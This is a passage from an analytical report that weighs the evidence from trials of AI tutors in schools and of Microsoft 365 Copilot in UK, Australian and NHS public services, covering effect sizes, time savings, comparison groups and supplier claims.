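Software also allows a more sensitive trial than laptops did, because an app can behave differently for two students in the same classroom. If a lottery assigned whole schools, a trial across Estonia's roughly 150 upper-secondary schools could reliably detect only gains of about 0.2 SD or more, or 0.13 SD after adjusting for earlier scores. If the lottery instead gave each of 20,000 students one of two versions of an app, the differences between schools would cancel out and the trial could detect a difference of about 0.04 SD. This would show which version teaches better, but not whether students would have been better off without either. Friends would also compare answers, which would shrink the measured difference.

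### England's AI tutors

In January 2026 England's Department for Education announced plans for AI tutoring tools that could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year, mainly in the last years before their exams at 16. Teachers were to help design and test the tools, and schools were to have them by the end of 2027.

The department has scheduled testing before supply, which the South Korean ministry promised but did not do. But it has also set the delivery date before knowing the results, much as ministers did when they announced the money for whiteboards. Checks that an AI tutor is safe, accurate and in line with the curriculum are necessary, and South Korea's teachers would have welcomed them. They would not show whether a 15-year-old who practises algebra with the tutor does better in the exam than one who spends the same time with a worksheet.

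### Agreements with AI companies

Several governments have made agreements directly with frontier AI companies. In 2025 Greece agreed with OpenAI to introduce an education version of ChatGPT, starting in a small group of secondary schools, and Iceland agreed with Anthropic to give teachers across the country access to its model Claude. Both governments called these pilots, which in this field has usually meant using a tool on a small scale first without measuring its effects. Iceland's choice to start with teachers has a practical advantage, since pupils lose little if the tool turns out to be unhelpful.

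El Salvador's government went much further in December 2025, when it agreed with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to bring the company's chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 state schools within two years. The plan is similar in scale and timetable to Peru's laptop programme.

Japan's education ministry took a slower route and paid companies to try out generative AI designed for schools. They included Fujitsu Japan, Konica Minolta Japan and the textbook publisher Tokyo Shoseki, which tested learning services built on its textbook data. In Tokyo Shoseki's report to the ministry, *教科書データ活用基盤の構築による学習サービスの品質向上の実現* (2026) has a section on how the company checked the effects. The ministry thus made evaluation part of each contract. The drawback is that the company that developed the service also reported on how well it worked, much as South Korea's publishers did in their survey.

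Israel gave the evaluation to its national authority for educational measurement, which does not sell anything to schools. Levi, Barzilai Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *הערכת התוכנית לשילוב בינה מלאכותית בחינוך*, measured how pupils used AI tools and evaluated a national "AI month" held in the 2024–25 school year. In each age group surveyed, between 55% and 59% of pupils said they used AI tools, but only about a quarter of secondary pupils said their school taught them how to use them. These figures measure only use, but they show that pupils in Israel had taken up AI without waiting for their schools, so lessons in using it well may matter more than access.

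### Limits in New York and Los Angeles

By contrast, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

The effects of a ban are as uncertain as those of a rollout. A ban may protect the practice children need to learn to write, or it may keep them from tools that would have helped. It will be hard to tell which is true in Los Angeles, because the moratorium covers every pupil in the district and leaves none to compare with. New York's limit stops at the end of middle school, but comparing 13-year-olds with 15-year-olds would mostly measure the effect of their difference in age. A comparison with similar districts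 that still allow AI would be better, but those districts may differ in other ways, as Madrid and Valencia did from the rest of Spain.

Either district could have lifted the limit in a few dozen schools chosen by lottery, then tested pupils there and in the schools that kept it. But many pupils have a phone at home. If those in the restricted schools did their homework with a chatbot every evening, the trial would measure the effect of banning AI for six hours a day, which is all that a school district can control.

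## Trials of AI tools for pupils and teachers

Researchers now know only slightly more about AI in schools than Peru's ministry knew about laptops when it ordered them. In a review that Stanford University's AI Hub for Education published on 10 November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 studies able to test cause and effect among 1,686 papers on AI relevant to schools, or about 3%. Eight months earlier, in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) had found 20 such studies among about 800 papers. None of the 20 had tested a tool on pupils in US schools.

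Of the 32 studies added since, 28 tested tools for pupils or students, and only five of those took place in US schools. Most of the others involved university students, who are older and have chosen to study. The count may be too low, because the team mainly searched one server for unpublished papers, used a language model for the first screening and stopped searching at the end of June 2026.

A minister looking for a quick summary would have found a much more positive one in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws. Some of the pooled experiments could not measure what AI added. In one, nursing students who studied three hours a week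 with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Other researchers had cited the 14 papers more than 3,000 times.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) gives a more careful average, a mean effect of 0.19 SD across 14 experiments, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.29. This average still combines very different tools and ways of using them. Beth Tipton, a meta-analysis specialist at Northwestern University, compares such averages to asking whether mathematics education works, which depends on how it is taught.

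### Scores with the tool and scores without it

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help pupils when they use it to understand new material than when they use it to produce their work, although neither use helps consistently. Unlike Peru's laptops, a chatbot can do a pupil's exercises for her, so researchers measure unaided performance, meaning how well people do on a later task without the AI tool they used earlier.

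The best-known trial of this kind took place in a Turkish secondary school in 2023. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 pupils over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session the pupils practised a topic that their teacher had just reviewed, then took an exam on it without any help. A lottery divided the classes into three groups for the practice:

- One group had only their textbooks and notes.
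- Another also had an ordinary chat window running GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which would solve an exercise if a pupil asked it to.
- The remaining pupils had a tutor built on GPT-4. It used guidance from their teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

| AI tool during practice | Practice score, compared with pupils without AI | Exam score without AI, compared with the same pupils |
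|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat window | 48% higher | 17% lower (−0.19 SD) |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No difference (−0.01 SD) |

Pupils' practice scores rose sharply with both tools, but the gains did not carry over to the exam. The ordinary chat window lowered exam scores by enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile on the topics covered, while the tutor neither lowered nor raised them. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pupils may have lost interest in the tutor once they realised it would not give them the answers.

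GPT-4 is now an old model, and in 2023 it got many of the exercises wrong. Some of the harm may therefore have come from pupils learning its mistakes, which newer models would make less often. But pupils might also copy more from a more accurate chatbot, so a better model could reduce the harm or increase it.

### Newer evidence on explaining and answering

Contractor and Reyes found that an ordinary chatbot can help. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A lottery decided which computer rooms could use AI, and the students' payment depended partly on their results. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were 0.21 SD ahead, just short of statistical significance.

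The researchers then read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Most of those who used it asked for explanations, and their advantage on the tests lasted. The 9% who had it do the work for them submitted much better essays than students without AI, but a week later they wrote slightly worse ones. This pattern matches the Turkish trial, but the result for the 9% comes from about seven students, who had also chosen how to use the tool.

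Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering learners towards explanations, hints or note-taking raised their scores on later tests by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two there was no gain.

An experiment with GPT-5 complicates the advice to withhold answers. Among 199 US college students, those who immediately received the right answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those whose chatbot first offered encouragement and hints. An answer can evidently teach something if the learner reads the explanation, but a Turkish teenager who wanted to finish an exercise had little reason to read one.

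Pupils are also poor judges of whether a tool is helping them. In an experiment in England with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered it better than those who only discussed it with a chatbot. Yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. A ministry that surveyed their satisfaction, as Thailand's government did with its tablets, would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot worked better.

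Most of these experiments were supervised, but much of pupils' use of AI happens at home. A study of 3.2 million answers on ALEKS, a mathematics practice website, gives some idea of the effect of unsupervised use. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on exercises that they could easily type into a chatbot than on exercises with graphs, which are harder to copy. In supervised tests, the odds of a right answer on the easily copied exercises fell by about 25% relative to the others. If 70% of students used to get an exercise right, a fall of that size would leave about 64% doing so. This is a natural experiment, so any other change that affected the two kinds of exercise differently would distort the result.

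### Trials in ordinary schools

In Nigeria, the World Bank tested an after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then based on GPT-4, while a teacher guided the sessions. Contractor and Reyes list gains of 0.24 and 0.21 standard deviations. Those are large effects for a six-week programme, but places were assigned by lottery, and the pupils who missed out had no extra sessions. As with the mathematics software in Beijing, the trial cannot separate the effect of the technology from the effect of more teaching time. The results support the programme as a whole, which is useful to a government able to staff it.

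A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone avoided this problem by using ordinary lessons. For eight weeks, teachers of 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 used Google's Gemini Guided Learning in half of their mathematics lessons. Pupils worked in pairs on objectives their teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. They gained 0.26 SD more than pupils who had the usual lessons. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more, so the programme may have widened the gap between strong and weak pupils. The pair work and discussion might have raised scores even without the tool. Google, which makes the tool, also helped run the trial.

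*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a much smaller British trial in which Google also took part. The trial covered 165 pupils in five secondary schools who were using Eedi's mathematics website. When a pupil needed help, it was decided at random whether a human tutor wrote the replies or a Google model drafted them for a human tutor to check. Pupils helped by the model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, against 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The result is promising for tutors, but schools would still have to pay somebody to check the messages.

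The longest trial of an AI tutor in state schools ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning website Khan Academy. Pupils used it during daily sessions for those behind in mathematics. The tutor asked questions and gave hints but did not give answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for pupils who took part throughout the second year.

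The AI probably contributed little to the gains, which were about what earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor would predict. Pupils also made little use of Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days he or she practised, and only 14.5% of pupils' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. South Korea's ministry had struggled to get pupils to log in to its AI textbooks. In Tennessee, timetabled sessions solved that problem, but pupils who made mistakes still usually carried on without asking for help.

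Even so, the programme was good value. It cost about $15 per pupil per year, or roughly $19 to $25 for each gain of 0.10 SD, compared with at least $80 for the same gain from Peru's laptops. The comparison somewhat overstates Khanmigo's advantage, because the Tennessee schools already had computers and staff for the sessions.

Oreopoulos and colleagues ran a separate experiment in the same district to isolate the AI's effect. More than 6,000 pupils used the same practice software for one lesson in March 2026, and a lottery gave some of them an AI tutor within it. The tutor slowed them down, so they attempted fewer questions, but they recovered better from their mistakes. A week later they scored no higher overall. The one encouraging result came from pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among them, those with the AI tutor did about three percentage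 points better on the first exercise they had practised, a gain of borderline statistical significance. Because the trial covered only one lesson, it does not rule out larger benefits from months of use.

| Trial | What the lottery compared | Effect on later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, after-school English | Guided sessions with a chatbot, against no sessions | +0.24 and +0.21 SD |
| Sierra Leone, mathematics lessons | AI in half the lessons, against usual lessons | +0.26 SD |
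| Tennessee, remedial mathematics | Practice software with an AI tutor, against usual remedial teaching, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 SD over a year |
| Tennessee, one mathematics lesson | The same software with and without an AI tutor | No overall gain after a week |
| Taiwan, five-month programming course | The same AI tutor, choosing exercises to suit each pupil or in a fixed order | +0.15 SD |

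The largest gains came from trials that compared AI with no sessions or with ordinary lessons, and the smallest from the trial that added AI to software pupils already had. This may be a coincidence, since the trials also differed in country, pupils' ages and length, but it is consistent with much of the benefit coming from structured practice. The Taiwanese trial, with 770 secondary pupils, shows that a tutor's design can matter, but not whether pupils would have done as well without a tutor. A comparison of two versions of Estonia's learning app would have the same limit.

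### Teachers' time

The evidence that AI saves teachers time is stronger than the evidence that it helps pupils learn. Two trials in England tested this for the Education Endowment Foundation, which funds research on what works in schools. The National Foundation for Educational Research evaluated both.

In the first trial, whose results came out in December 2024, 259 science teachers planned lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13 over ten weeks. Those who used ChatGPT, with a guide to help them, spent 31% less time on preparation than teachers who avoided AI, saving about 25 minutes a week. The second trial, in autumn 2025, involved 464 primary teachers in 108 schools. It tested Aila, a lesson planner from Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free teaching materials. Aila suggests a national curriculum objective and matching activities, and the teacher refines the plan. Teachers using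 it spent two and a half hours a week on preparation, about 49 minutes less than the others.

Aila saved more minutes than ChatGPT only because the primary teachers had more to prepare. As a share of the comparison group's time, Aila saved about a quarter and ChatGPT almost a third. Part of this difference may be due to the rules for the comparison groups. The researchers asked the science teachers in the comparison group to plan without any AI, whereas the primary teachers only had to avoid Aila and could use other AI tools. The Aila trial therefore measured Aila's benefit over whatever teachers would otherwise have used, including ChatGPT.

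Teachers reported their own hours in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so enthusiasm or politeness could have affected the figures. The judgements of lesson quality were less open to such bias because, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *New trial will find out if Oak’s AI-powered lesson planning tool*, a panel assessed the materials without knowing which teachers had used Aila. Neither trial found that AI made lessons worse.

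Use of the tools fell during both trials. In the Aila group, 81% of teachers tried the planner at least once, but fewer than one in five said afterwards that it had meaningfully influenced their planning and teaching. Newer teachers and those less sure of their subject benefited most, while many experienced teachers preferred to adapt lessons they already had. Because use fell, the saving of 49 minutes, averaged over ten weeks, may overestimate the saving over a whole school year.

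The English trials did not test what pupils learned, but a trial in Turkey did. It involved 193 teachers of grades 5 to 12 and their 2,816 pupils. Some teachers received a GPT-4o assistant for a semester, and the others received nothing new. The assistant did not change average exam scores, but it made pupils less motivated and somewhat less confident, and it lowered scores among pupils of teachers whose classes had been performing below the median. Teachers had mostly used it to produce materials, which they accepted with little revision.

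In *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, Meltzer (2026) linked the loss of motivation to pupils knowing that their teachers use AI. The Turkish trial does not support the advice to hide AI use from pupils, because nobody told them about the assistant and their motivation still fell. They more likely noticed that the materials were duller or fitted their class less well, though the trial cannot confirm this.

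A different kind of AI support has helped weaker teachers. In a US trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, some tutors received AI suggestions during sessions on how to respond to a pupil. Their pupils were about four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and pupils of less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained most. One possible reason is that a tutor who receives a suggested question still has to teach, whereas a teacher who receives a finished worksheet can simply hand it out. Walker and colleagues caution that the two trials differ in too many ways to establish this.

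### Changing models and comparison groups that use AI

The laptops in Peru's winning schools were much the same machines in 2016 as in 2009, so a result from one year applied to the next. AI products change far faster. On 29 January 2026, in the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened without pupils having to click on it. According to the message records, there was no detectable change in how often pupils used it. Khan Academy made a bigger change after the trial ended, so the published results describe a product that schools can no longer get.

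*Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, another Stanford publication, raises the same problem that tools change before evaluations of them are published. The English experiment on note-taking appeared in a journal in 2026, but its pupils had used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022.

Findings about how pupils use an AI tool can stay relevant longer than findings about its errors. If a trial fails because the model makes mistakes in algebra, the result is a poor guide to how the next model will perform. But pupils did not ask Khanmigo for help, and a more capable model would not fix that unless it also drew them into conversation. The Turkish pupils' habit of asking for answers could also continue with models newer than GPT-4. Old favourable results deserve as much caution as old disappointing ones, because a company's update may make a tutor more likely to solve the exercise.

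One response is to run many short trials. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), school staff led trials of Medly, an AI tutor that gives feedback on written answers to science questions for GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at 16. A lottery decided which pupils used Medly and which revised as usual. A school can repeat a trial like this each time the product changes. But a few weeks of revision cannot show whether the gains last. In Tennessee, it took two years of data to learn that scores improved most once the programme had settled in.

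The other difficulty is that the comparison group can use AI too. In Peru, the ministry controlled where almost all the laptops went, at least at first. Nobody can keep teenagers in a comparison group from opening a free chatbot at home. If AI has the same effect on everyone who uses it, then

measured effect = effect on a user × (share using AI in the trial group − share using AI in the comparison group)

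Suppose a tool raises a user's scores by 0.20 SD, and 90% of the trial group and 50% of the comparison group use it or something equivalent. The trial will then find an effect of about 0.08 SD. The number of schools a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting 0.08 SD takes about six times as many schools as detecting 0.20 SD. If the tool harms its users, the trial will understate the harm in the same way.

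Contractor and Reyes prevented unapproved AI use by having staff watch the students in a computer room, which no school system could do for a year. A ministry may not want such a strict comparison. Once most pupils have a chatbot, the practical choice is between an official tool and whatever pupils would use without it. Researchers can compare these options correctly by leaving the comparison group free to use AI, as the Aila trial did with teachers, provided that they record how much the group uses.

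### Suppliers' evidence

Most AI products have had no independent trial, so schools have only the supplier's claims to rely on. England's Department for Education funded a pilot to check such claims. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026), a small number of education technology companies submitted portfolios of evidence between April 2025 and March 2026, and trained reviewers judged these against fixed criteria.

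Lucas (2026) reports in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'* that the evidence was often fragmented and did not match what schools needed. Many firms made claims about their products, but most of the claims were "impossible to substantiate". The pilot covered education technology in general, including products without AI. Companies without good evidence had little reason to take part, so the evidence across the whole market is probably even weaker.

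An unsubstantiated claim may still be true, and rigorous tests are expensive. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* lists a grant of £433,589 for a trial that lasted one term and did not measure pupils' learning. A small company could not easily pay for such a trial, and might replace its product before the results arrived.

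Public money can fill some of the gap. The department and the foundation are setting up a national "testbed" to study products in English schools and colleges (Education Endowment Foundation, *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base*). In June 2026 the foundation also opened a £2.5 million fund for studies of how generative AI affects learning, including whether pupils let it do their thinking for them (Kenney, 2026, *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*). The fund would pay for five trials the size of Aila's. Schools in England are due to have AI tutoring tools by the end of 2027, so a study that follows pupils for a full school year would have to start by autumn 2026 to report before then.

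## AI in other public services and how far the school comparison holds

Governments are also buying AI for their own staff. The product they have tested most is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It drafts text, summarises meetings and long email threads, and searches the user's files. Officials hoped it would save time, so most trials asked staff how many minutes they had saved.

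### The UK's cross-government trial

From October to December 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies. Its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), put the average time saved at 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. Staff estimated their own savings by choosing a band, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and analysts averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands, counting the top one as 60 minutes. About 17% of staff noticed no clear saving, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

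The trial had no comparison group, and only 7,115 people, or 36% of those with licences, answered the survey. They were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, but according to usage records, about 20% of licence holders had not opened it in the previous 30 days. If the people who did not reply saved half as much time as those who did, the average saving falls to about 18 minutes, and if they saved none, it falls to about nine.

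A ministerial statement to UK Parliament (2025) called the trial's method "robust" and its findings "eye-opening". Computer Weekly reported that the results showed civil servants could save nearly two weeks a year. Microsoft, the supplier, more cautiously described the trial as a "user perception study" in *What Happens When You Give 20,000 People Copilot*.

### Time saved and productivity

The Department for Business and Trade took part with 1,000 licences and evaluated its own pilot. It gave about 70% of the licences to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), is based mainly on diaries that 300 licence holders kept for a week. Volunteers were about twice as likely to return a diary as the randomly chosen staff.

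Staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without the tool. If they had thrown the result away, or done the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time as lost. On the department's figures, these corrections cut the average saving per task from about an hour to under half an hour. Slide presentations went from 0.8 hours saved to none, and images from 1.5 hours saved to half an hour lost. The correction for extra tasks is strict, because a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have minuted may still be useful.

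Even after these corrections, the people who kept diaries saved about two hours a week, or 24 minutes a day, which is almost the same as the cross-government figure. The two reports seem to conflict because the department also found no evidence that the time saved had led to higher productivity. This is not a null result, because the department had not measured output. The evaluators wrote that examining productivity "was not a key aim" and that they had collected little data on it. Their main evidence was that six colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement.

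The evaluators watched six staff with Copilot and five without do short tasks, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used the tool. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 for the others. They made slides nearly eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the non-users scored 5. In Excel they were slower and less accurate. With so few people, one skilled participant could have reversed any of these results. Still, the slides show why time saved is a poor measure on its own, since they would have looked like a success in a survey that asked only about time.

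### Trials with a comparison or a lottery

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimates that users saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The department surveyed 1,716 staff with licences and 2,535 without, then adjusted for job, grade and attitude to AI. The comparison group improves on the earlier UK reports, but the department had given out licences first come, first served, often on the recommendation of managers or colleagues. Staff also estimated their own time, and there was no survey before the trial.

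The estimates are hard to reconcile. Users reported saving 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails. If the 19-minute figure is a total, they must have lost time on other tasks. If it is the average for each task, the total is about two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random, so keen staff were no more likely than others to get one. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, licence holders reported saving 2–3% of their working week, or about an hour, after analysts adjusted for uneven use and for who answered the survey. That is less than half the cross-government figure of 26 minutes a day, though it still relies on users' own reports.

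In October 2025 HMRC began supplying 32,000 Copilot licences, with 50,000 planned for 2026. Horton (2025) reports in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* that an earlier pilot had projected savings of two million hours a year. Across 50,000 people, that is 40 hours each, or a little under an hour a week, which is consistent with the cautious estimate.

Software developers reported the largest saving. More than 1,000 of them in 50 UK departments and agencies tried AI coding assistants from Microsoft and Google and estimated that they saved 56 minutes a day (Markson, 2025, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*).

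### Australia

Australia's government tried Copilot earlier, from January to June 2024, with about 5,765 licences in 56 agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) found that only a third of participants used it every day. Of those surveyed, 69% said it made them faster and 61% said it improved their work. Some estimated they saved up to an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches, while up to 7% said it added time to some tasks. Staff had volunteered for the trial, and only 831 answered the final survey.

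The Australian Treasury ran its own 14-week trial of Copilot with 218 staff. Beforehand, only 6% expected Copilot to help with less than a quarter of their work, but afterwards 59% said it had helped with less than a quarter. The Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) also asked managers, who had less reason than users to justify having a licence, how Copilot had affected their teams' work. Of the managers, 59% saw no effect, while 63% of users saw a positive one. The evaluation found no clear evidence of better results and recommended introducing Copilot gradually, with an experiment once the product had matured.

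They also calculated that a mid-level official needs to move only about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of the licence. Even HMRC's estimate of the time saved is well above that, so Copilot could be worth buying although its benefits are smaller than the headlines claim. This depends on staff using the time for something better. Some in the UK trade department spent it on policy work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

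### What time savings leave out

The best measurement of the time AI saves comes from private firms. Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe, Nicole Immorlica and Christopher Stanton, the first three of them Microsoft researchers, ran a randomised trial with 7,137 workers in 66 firms (*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, 2025). Software records, rather than surveys, showed that workers who used the AI tool spent about two hours a week less on email in the second half of the six-month trial. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of work. So office workers' belief that AI saves them time has better support than the belief of teachers in England that whiteboards would raise attainment, but the benefit to the employer is still unclear.

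The evaluations by the Government Digital Service, the two UK departments and the Australian agencies also did not measure how many cases were closed, how many mistakes finished documents contained, or how long the public waited. The two departments asked staff about the quality of their work, but people who like a tool tend to rate it highly.

### The NHS and the 43 minutes

England's health service made the largest purchase on the least detailed evidence. In October 2025 the UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* announced that Copilot could save staff 43 minutes a day, after a trial with more than 30,000 people in 90 organisations. The announcement did not explain how the saving was measured or what it was compared with.

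Its figures also conflict. The government forecast that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month, but at 43 minutes a day, the 30,000 people in the trial alone would save about 430,000 hours over 20 working days. The forecast seems to come from a different method. It includes 83,333 hours saved on note-taking in a million online meetings, which is exactly five minutes a meeting, and 271,000 hours saved on 10.3 million emails, or about a minute and a half each. Those savings look like assumptions multiplied by the number of meetings and emails rather than measurements.

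In June 2026 NHS England announced that it would supply Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff by October. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* cites the same 43 minutes a day as the justification. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) puts the deal at roughly £120 million, or about £240 a person. If that pays for one year and an hour of staff time costs £20, Copilot needs to free about three useful minutes a day. It may well do so, but the NHS has not published the evidence that would confirm it, and a service that budgets for 43 minutes could end up badly short of staff time.

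| Trial | Licences | Who received them | Basis of the result | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 12 public bodies | 20,000 | Staff across departments | Survey of 7,115 users | 26 minutes a day | Government Digital Service |
| UK trade department | 1,000 | 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | 300 diaries | Under half an hour per task; productivity not measured | Department for Business and Trade |
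| UK benefits department | 3,549 | Volunteers and nominees | Surveys of users and non-users | 19 minutes a day | Department for Work and Pensions |
| UK tax authority | 3,000 | Chosen at random | Users' reports, adjusted | About an hour a week | Collab365 Spaces |
| NHS | More than 30,000 | Staff in 90 organisations | Not explained in the announcement | 43 minutes a day | UK government |
| Australia, 56 agencies | About 5,765 | Volunteers | Surveys, 831 replies at the end | Up to an hour a day on some tasks | Digital Transformation Agency |
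| Australian Treasury | 218 | Applicants | Surveys of users and managers | 59% of managers saw no effect | Australian Treasury |

### Almost free licences in the United States

US federal agencies had even less reason to wait for evidence, because suppliers charged them almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for a year at $1 per agency. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency. In September Microsoft gave a free year of Copilot to agencies on its most expensive office software licence, and xAI offered Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency.

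At that price an agency can afford to find out whether a tool is useful, but it has little reason to check, because a cost-benefit study would cost far more than the licence. The main costs are staff time for training and security checks, and the price of renewal. By renewal, staff may rely on the tool, and if nobody has measured what it does, the agency will have only their enthusiasm to weigh against the new price.

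### Similarities with school devices

NHS England came closest to repeating the school rollouts when it committed to supplying half a million people with the tool without publishing any comparison with staff who did not have it. HMRC did better, and its projection was modest. The Australian government did better still, because it ran a trial and published the weaknesses of its evidence.

The evidence is missing for a different reason than in the school cases. Thailand's five pilot schools were too few to detect any realistic effect. The UK trial, with 20,000 licences, was large enough, but it lacked a comparison group and a measure of work done. If officials had drawn the recipients by lottery from 40,000 staff, they could have detected an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations on any outcome they recorded for everyone, though sharing between colleagues would have blurred the comparison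 somewhat.

**Reporting use as success.** The cross-government report gives an adoption rate of 83%, but it counts anyone who used Copilot at least once in 30 days. Records from the trade department show that the department's licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, just over one a day. This average is still more useful to a ministry than Thailand's count of classrooms with tablets in use, because it shows how much staff used the tool.

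One Laptop per Child's $100 laptop ended up costing about $200. AI licences at $1 are a more extreme case of a low opening price, and the price can change whenever a contract ends.

AI may make public services more dependent on suppliers than the school devices did. Thailand's ministry replaced one tablet maker with another, but an assistant that reads an organisation's email and files is much harder to replace. The Digital Transformation Agency chose Copilot partly because existing government contracts with Microsoft made it quick to supply, and participants worried about being locked in. Departments can instead build or adapt their own tools, as the trade department did with Redbox, a government chatbot, but few have the engineers to do so.

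### Differences from school devices

Software improves while officials are still evaluating it. The Department for Business and Trade tried Redbox from December 2024 to March 2025. By February 2026 it had rebuilt the tool for particular tasks, such as checking the quality of advice to ministers, and renamed it DBT Assist, according to the department's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026). Its evaluation of the trial, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out that September, 18 months after the trial ended, and by then the government had replaced the department with a new one.

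As with AI tools for pupils, old results are a better guide to people's habits than to what the current model can do. Peru's ministry could not expect its laptops to improve on their own, so a disappointing trial gave it a stronger reason to stop than a similar trial of AI would.

Staff, like pupils, use chatbots without waiting for an official rollout. The Australian government ran its trial partly because public tools had spread so fast that officials needed a safe way to experiment. An official assistant may therefore be worth having even if it saves no time, as long as it keeps confidential documents out of personal accounts. A government could check this by asking staff which tools they use, both before and after introducing the assistant.

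South Korea's AI textbooks showed that a government can cancel software without being left with a million tablets, but cancelling is harder once an organisation has reorganised its work around the tool. The NHS expects savings that could reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year. If a hospital cuts secretarial posts because it expects the tool to save every other employee 43 minutes a day, it will still be short of secretaries after it ends the subscription.

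Finally, saving time is one aim of office software, so evidence that people spend less time on email shows a real, if limited, benefit. Pupils' time on laptops was only a means to learning, and there was no comparable evidence of benefit when governments ordered the laptops.

### Errors that reach the public

An unused laptop wasted money but did little harm to the child, whereas a wrong dose in a letter to a patient or a wrong date in a benefit decision can harm someone who never agreed to the experiment. In the trade department's diaries, 22% of respondents had noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact, and another 11% were unsure. The Department for Work and Pensions kept its trial away from Jobcentres, where staff deal with claimants, but NHS England expects its staff to use Copilot to draft patient letters and help discharge patients from wards.

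From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically compared welfare payments with income averaged over the year, and unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. It caused harm because officials applied one wrong method to a huge number of cases and left claimants to correct the errors.

People make mistakes too, so researchers need to find out whether AI raises or lowers the rate. That takes more evidence than a time survey provides. Suppose one letter in 1,000 contains a serious mistake when staff write it unaided, and two in 1,000 do when they start from an AI draft. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to check about 23,500 letters of each kind. A hospital group could do that, but researchers could not detect the difference from 300 diaries. If a health service sent a million letters a month from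 AI drafts, about 1,000 more of them would contain serious mistakes than if staff had written them unaided.

### The case for adopting early

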